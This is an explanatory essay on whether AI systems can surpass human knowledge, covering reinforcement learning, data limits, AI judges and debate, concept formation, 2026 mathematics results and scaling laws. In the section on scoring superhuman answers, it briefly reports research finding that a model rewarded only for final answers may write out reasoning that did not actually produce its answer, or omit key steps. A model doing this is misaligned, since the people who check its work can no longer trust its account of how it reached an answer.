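Another reply concerns what "new" means. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense no answer is ever new. In practice, a model is limited to the answers it can reach with a realistic amount of computing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend this range by making a model better at elementary steps. A big enough gain in reliability on each step amounts to a new ability on long problems. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 70,000, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it succeeds on about 36%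 of its attempts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also gives direct evidence that models can learn to solve problems they had never solved before. Sun, Cao and colleagues wrote puzzles in a made-up programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed every test problem even with 128 attempts, and ordinary training didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

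Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) convincingly reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained very small models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as it had for Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems beyond the original range. Training on much harder problems did not. On this account, reinforcement learning extends ability at the edge of what a model can already do, and standard mathematics tests mostly don't show this because pretraining covers their content so well.

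Later work from 2026 mostly fits this account. *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning taught a model to chain more steps together only if its earlier training had included some short chains. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

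Ordinary training has so far produced modest results. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they started from. The trained models improved mainly by finishing within the length limit and by being right more often on problems that the original could already solve. Problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

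Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that reinforcement learning raised the share of competition problems a small model solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.3% to 19.8%, but left the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) at about 61%. The sampling method that had nearly matched reinforcement learning on easier tests gave no consistent gain on these problems. The researchers also had the base model write most of each solution, using the trained model's choice only at the roughly 4% of places where the two models' top choices for the next word differed. This recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1 and raised pass@256 to 67.5%, significantly above the trained model's score. The trained model had therefore learned choices that helped solve more problems than it could solve by itself.

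These experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, but that it can also extend what the model can do if trainers keep choosing problems slightly beyond its current ability. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so the results are weak evidence about what the leading companies' systems can do. Some of those systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved, so training on human work evidently does not limit a system to reproducing that work.

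### Running out of human data

AlphaZero needed no human data, but the other two methods depend on it. Averaging needs many people who make different mistakes, and reinforcement learning on language models works only because pretraining on human text has already made good answers likely enough to find. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

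The obvious substitute for human data is data that AI systems generate themselves, but simply training on it can make models worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually became useless. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that models did not collapse if each generation was also trained on the original human data and all the earlier generated data.

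To improve, and not just avoid collapse, a model needs information it doesn't already have. A verifier can supply this by picking out correct solutions for training. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a thousand attempts will contain about ten correct solutions. A stronger teacher can also supply it. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a more capable model, unlike reinforcement learning, clearly raised the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts. The most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher, so it would have to teach itself by using much more computing on each answer and then learning from the results, as AlphaZero did.

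Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models are already helping to make better training data for later models. They also expect that data which systems generate themselves, in simulations and by acting in the real world, may overcome the shortage of training data "relatively smoothly". Some researchers would go further and have systems learn from experience alone. The shortage is probably not a serious obstacle in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate many problems and check the answers. In other fields, the difficulty is telling which generated answers are good.

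### Who scores superhuman answers

A system can be trained to give better answers than any person could only if something can recognise those answers as better. In some fields this is easy. Someone who could never have found a proof can still run a proof checker on it, and a test suite can show that a program is faster than any a person has written. But *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that relies on such checks as fundamentally limited to tasks where they are available.

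Elsewhere, developers can use another AI model as a judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. A flawless model agrees with the judge only where the judge is right, so it scores 80%, while an exact copy of the judge scores 100%. If a model is more accurate than the judge, training it to raise this score would make it less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that real AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

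Human examiners have the same problem if they mark answers against what they already believe. They can do better by checking the reasoning behind an answer, as a referee does with a paper, but only if the reasoning is clear enough to follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only final answers does not ensure such clear reasoning. A model may write out an argument that is easy to check but had no influence on its answer, or one that did influence the answer but leaves out key steps. In arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, rewarding correct steps as well helped, but the researchers already knew every correct step.

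AI systems might also help people judge which answers are right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this by having two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This is encouraging, but the judges could easily have understood the story if they had read it. It is much less clear that debate would work if the judges could not understand the subject even with all the facts in front of them.

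For many important questions, the only other test is what happens in the real world. Companies and governments can eventually find out whether a strategy or policy worked, but a single result may take years, and luck affects it too. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play millions of games and find out who won each one as soon as it ended.

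## Whether AI can form concepts that humans have not

A proof that no person could have found may still use only ideas that people already had. Some of the largest advances in human thought introduced new concepts, such as energy or natural selection, that let people ask questions they could not have asked before. Genewein and colleagues discuss co-author Alexander Lerchner's idea of a possible "abstraction barrier", where a system trained on human concepts may recombine them without finding new ones.

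Recombining ideas is hard to distinguish from inventing new ones, especially in mathematics, where every new concept is defined in terms of older ones. For example, a prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly, so anyone who understood whole numbers and division could have understood the definition. The achievement was noticing that this combination, among countless useless ones, was worth naming. In principle, then, a system that only recombines existing concepts could reach any concept that can be defined in terms of them. If there is a barrier, it more plausibly lies in finding the useful combinations. There are far too many to try, and a system trained on human work may look only near the ones that people have already found useful.

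### Induction, deduction and the invention of hypotheses

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, gives a reason to expect a barrier in physics. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the street and it is raining, so the street is wet.
- Induction gets a rule from many cases. The street has been wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the street.
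- Abduction guesses an explanation for something surprising. The street is wet, so perhaps it rained. If no known rule explains the surprise, abduction may have to invent one.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His test case is general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

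Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the observations almost perfectly. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan.

Zahavy also rejects the view, associated with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of data compression. On this view, the best theory *T* for some data *D* is the one with the smallest total length

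$$L(T) + L(D \mid T)$$

where the first term is the length of the theory and the second is the length of whatever must still be written down to recover the data from it. Adding Vulcan to Newton's theory costs only a few numbers, for the planet's mass and orbit. General relativity needs a whole new geometry, so a system guided by compression might have preferred the planet.

Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, since it needs premises. Einstein got his from imagined situations. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a person in a box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which is known as the equivalence principle.

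Much of the remaining work was deduction, and Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do it if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

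The history of relativity is good evidence that fitting data would not have been enough to discover it, but Zahavy's conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction goes well beyond that evidence. Because the prediction error was already low, training on planetary data would not push a model towards relativity, but a trained model might still suggest a new hypothesis when two theories conflict. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice such a conflict, for example between the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time.

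Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles require abduction, because each one gives only two to five examples of a hidden rule. The best model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore hard to reconcile with the general claim. He responds that these puzzles leave out the physical simulation behind Einstein's idea. He proposes giving AI a world model, an internal model of how an environment changes, so that it can try out imagined actions such as cutting a lift's cable. That might help, but the evidence that it is necessary comes mostly from one physicist, Einstein, describing his own thinking. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation.

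### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model can predict something well without having the right concept of it. In *What has a foundation model found?* (2025), which Zahavy cites, Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

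$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

in which *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that a model has formed a concept. An orbit is a regular curve, so a model can often predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve, with no notion of force. Under Newton's law of gravitation, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter, and the same law covers falling stones as well as planets. To test whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues adapted it to new tasks that depended on the law, such as working out the forces. The model had predicted orbits well, but it failed to apply Newton's mechanics to the new tasks and behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb.

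This result is a useful warning against treating good predictions as proof of understanding, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can ever discover. The model was trained only on orbits, so little in its training favored a law that also explains falling stones. Johannes Kepler also described the orbits accurately, nearly eighty years before Newton published the law behind them. Testing a large language model presents the opposite problem, because its training text includes thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law.

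### The Einstein test

One way around that problem is to keep the discovery out of the training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own.

A fuller version of this "Einstein test" is meant to keep developers from building a system around one known answer. The developers first submit the system's design and training method. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The testers explain the puzzle scientists faced at the time, without highlighting facts that only later proved crucial. The system can request experiments, and experts supply any results that the equipment of the period could have produced. To pass, the system must reach an answer formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

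Formal equivalence can miss the concept, as special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of 1905, illustrates. It contains the formula

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here *t* and *x* are the time and place of an event for one observer, *t′* is its time for a second observer moving at speed *v*, and *c* is the speed of light. For a clock that moves with the second observer, *x* equals *vt*, and the formula reduces to *t′* = *t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so the clock records eight years while ten pass for the first observer.

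According to Zahavy, earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré called *t′* a "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be simply time. A system that wrote down the formula but treated *t′* as a calculating device would have the right equation without Einstein's concept. The examiners would have to ask further questions, such as what two clocks would show if one made a fast round trip.

### Models trained only on old text

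Several developers have trained language models on historical text, and these models could in principle take the Einstein test. Michael Hla describes one version of his model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, as having 3.29 billion parameters. He first trained a base model on general text from before 1900, then made five training passes through a filtered collection of physics texts from the same period. The next stages are training on example answers and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, which is shorter than many physics papers.

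*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Both of Einstein's theories of relativity are older than the cutoff, so Talkie cannot be tested on them. It could be tested on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent.

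So far, Levine and colleagues have reported a more modest experiment. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct solutions were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest an understanding of inverse functions. That interpretation is reasonable, but changing a sign is a very small step compared with inventing a theory. The models improved slowly as more computing power was used to train them.

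Neither project has shown a model rediscovering relativity or quantum theory, but a failure by models this small would be weak evidence about larger ones. Talkie was trained on less than a thousandth of the human text that Epoch AI estimates is available today. Its training text is also mostly English, although Einstein and many of the physicists around him published in German. Scanning errors reduce performance further. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

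A success would be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and catalogues misdate some documents. If even 0.01% of Talkie's training text were modern, that would be 26 million tokens, or a few hundred books. Hla's standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a separate version without it.

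Later training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during this training, and a smaller version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists afterward. A judge trained on texts about relativity could distort the result of an Einstein test more seriously. By rewarding every small step in the right direction, it could lead a model to a theory the model would never have found alone.

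Larger historical models would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than the systems of late 2026, so a clean historical test of today's best AI may never be possible. The alternative is to give AI systems everything people know now and see whether they discover something new.

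### Open problems solved in 2026

Most evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the new annualized rate is about 16 times as high.

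A sceptic might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can come from trying many cases rather than from a new idea. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. The conjecture that it always does so fails at *n* = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41.

The figures do not support this suspicion. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report almost the same share for AI, with counterexamples making up 78 (21%) of the 372 results that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which produced a result for roughly one in eleven. The two counts may overlap, but in both, most of the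 AI results are general proofs.

Counts like these are weaker evidence of whether AI can form new concepts. People posed every problem on the lists using concepts they already had, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI can find a new question worth asking. Ranking by mentions also favours problems with a large literature, which gives a system more human ideas to combine. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which uses older lists of famous problems, calls this kind of measure crude because the value of a mathematical contribution is hard to quantify.

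The proofs themselves are more informative, and some clearly draw on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Two solutions used it, on problems that Sauer considered about as different as problems can be. He still called the solutions "deeply creative".

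An earlier result fits the same pattern. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

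These cases are evidence that AI can recombine human ideas from distant fields better than most specialists could. They make the abstraction barrier less important than it first appears, because recombining existing ideas was enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But they are not evidence that the barrier doesn't exist.

### Record elliptic curves

The recent search for unusual elliptic curves shows in more detail what AI can do with one human technique. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

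$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

Mathematicians are especially interested in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The straight line that just touches the curve at this point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution. Drawing more lines through known solutions gives infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the smallest number of solutions needed to generate all the others this way, apart from a finite set that cannot generate infinitely many. This curve needs only one, so its rank is 1.

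High-ranking curves are extremely hard to find. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that people took 18 years to make their last advance before the AI searches, and that Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31. Claude needed only days to beat the record, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

In October 2026, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li raised the record rank again, to at least 32. The record page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent solutions for their curve, whose equation contains a 106-digit number. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, adds that the rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

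Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. People had supplied the concept of rank, the question and the basic method, and the AI made the search much more productive.

It is still unknown whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Finding a curve of rank 33 would rule out a limit of 32 but not a limit of 50. A proof either way would need an argument about all elliptic curves, or a method of constructing curves of every rank, and might well need a new concept. An AI system that supplied such a concept would have done something quite different from finding another record-rank curve.

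### Whether others use a concept that AI introduced

The usual sign of a valuable mathematical concept is that other people use it on problems it was not made for. Sauer's trick has this kind of record. Sauer and Sabine Braun used it in a paper, Hannah Alpert extended their work, and OpenAI's model then applied the trick to two more problems. None of the AI results of 2026 has yet given mathematicians a new concept with a comparable record.

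Some of the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers may later become concepts that mathematicians need for other proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who knows much of this mathematics well, writes that the papers contain "clever new ideas" and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with these ideas once they understood them. His opinion is worth taking seriously, but a clever idea inside one proof is not necessarily a concept that is needed elsewhere. Two months is also too short a time to judge, since Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854 and Einstein turned to it for his theory of gravity in 1912.

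A new concept may also be hard to recognise. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 proofs. For the rest, readers can compare a proof with earlier papers but cannot see how the model arrived at its main idea. Some of the mathematics is also hard to follow. Quanta Magazine reports that experts could not understand the outline of November's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

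Current training methods do little to reward a model for forming concepts for general use. Reinforcement learning with a verifier rewards a correct proof of a given statement, so it rewards a new definition only if the definition helps prove that statement. Developers could instead score a definition by how much it shortens many different proofs. A definition that takes ten lines to state and saves three lines in each proof reduces the total length once four proofs use it. This applies the compression idea to mathematics, and it has the weakness Zahavy identified, that a good concept may make everything longer until someone finds the problems it helps solve.

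Other AI models may be the first to use a concept that an AI forms. Aaronson would like to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he notes that people could also leave it to AI models to understand and apply new ideas. The models might then use a helpful new definition in their proofs for some time before any mathematician learned what it meant.

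## What more computing power and data can buy

The simplest way to get a more capable system is to train a larger model of the same kind on more data. AI companies have spent heavily on this for years, largely because the results are so regular. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, its data or the computing power that goes into training. A simple version is

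$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the computing power, *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs, and *L*∞ is a floor. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect reader could not always guess the next word of a novel. More computing power reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, the reducible error.

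If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, so it removes about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

That exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as they increased computing power, data or the number of parameters. They advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), recommending that developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher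 with a quarter of the parameters and about the same computing power.

Developers no longer follow that ratio closely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that the leading models exceed it by up to 100 times, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run afterward. Scaling laws are reliable only near the range researchers have tested, and Genewein and colleagues mention cases where simple ones broke down.

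### What effective compute is made of

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three factors.

| Factor | Growth a year | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | Fairly certain, after six decades of steady improvement |
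| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | About a decade of data, and it depends on investors |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | Estimates range from about 3 to 6 |

If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, computing power per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, or about 10-fold after rounding down. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in computing power for the largest training runs. Errors in these rates compound quickly. At 10-fold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 100,000 over five years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the five-year factor would be nearly 6 million. If algorithms improved threefold but spending stopped growing, it would be about 1,800.

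The figure for algorithms is the hardest to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates of yearly improvement: about 2.8 times from Epoch AI, based on the required computing power halving every eight months; about 4 times from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 3 times from a study of prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price study's figure is based on what users pay to run models.

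Patel and Han tried to measure the gain directly by training small models with different combinations of the best public model designs and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the experiments. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Patel and Han also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they let very large runs work without breaking down. The factors in the table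 are therefore not fully independent. If training runs stopped growing, some of the progress in algorithms would probably stop too. Better data also has limits, since developers may run short of human text.

### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their models, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is an exception. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data, which is equivalent to training it to compress that data. A good predictor can give likely words short codes, so the text takes up less space.

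OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers look up the probability the model gives to "chocolate" after "I really like". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. OpenAI measured this on a fixed collection of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each one into a typical probability for the right token.

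| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then fitted trend lines to OpenAI's 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. The ratio depends on how METR draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*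 (2026) gives a later range of four to ten.

This is surprising because, under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly. Something must have changed. Raschka points out that a plot of the same losses against training compute is missing, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used far more computing power or used it better.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the most plausible explanation for why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power for training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. Anthropic's loss also seems to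 have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

A rough calculation also supports the idea of catching up. With an exponent of 0.05, going from 0.99 to 0.76 takes about 200 times as much effective compute if there is no floor, and about 20,000 times as much if the floor is 0.4. Tenfold growth a year would give an increase of several thousand times over the same period, which falls between these figures. The fall since GPT-3.5 is therefore not obviously out of line with the usual trend, although its timing is. This is only a check on plausibility, because the exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown.

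The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. The change might have hidden some earlier progress, but it came too early to explain a break in 2026. Recent models may also do unusually well on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared loss on code, web text and other material for 19 models with downloadable weights, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relation between loss and ability. AI systems may also have sped up progress by helping with research.

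### What a lower loss is worth

A model can become much more capable without its loss falling. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures how well the raw pretrained model predicts text, so it doesn't reflect later training. Kaplan worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

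Ivanov estimated how much AI progress comes from something other than better prediction, as measured by loss. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among his 19 models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with downloadable weights. That puts the share at about half (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). The models cover only 18 months, and the share may differ at the companies with the strongest systems.

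Loss can also fall quickly without a matching jump in ability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra tokens while answering, so a model that reasons well at length can score highly despite a middling loss. This hypothesis is reasonable, since both indexes let models write as much as they need.

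Loss is also an average over every token, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 100 determines whether a program works, and training raises the model's probability of getting it right from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.04, about half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the model now succeeds half the time instead of almost never. Slightly better guesses about variable names could reduce loss by the same amount and do almost nothing for the user.

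### Sudden abilities

It is hard to forecast which abilities a given amount of computing power will produce. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than chance but performance jumped in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

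Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The model's steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a jump when researchers count only fully correct answers. When they switched to smoother scores, most of the jumps Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined disappeared.

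The reply convincingly explains many jumps, but it leaves some questions open. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until loss fell below a particular value, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. The jumps are also real for practical purposes, because a user who needs the correct sum gets little from nine correct digits out of ten.

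Smooth scores help with forecasting only if researchers know beforehand which ones to watch. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's expectation of transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. The loss may well reach that level when the formula predicts, but the formula does not predict what the model will then be able to do.

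### Returns to thinking for longer

Developers can also use computing power while a model is answering, and to some extent this can replace training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play.

Language models gain a lot from repeated attempts when a verifier can pick out a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the share with at least one correct answer kept rising over thousands of attempts, but returns flattened after a few hundred because voting and AI judges stopped getting better at choosing the correct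 answer.

Even with a perfect verifier, each further gain takes more attempts than the last. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and one that solves it once in a million attempts needs about 3 million. Each tenfold increase in attempts mainly adds problems that the model is about a tenth as likely to solve on any one attempt.

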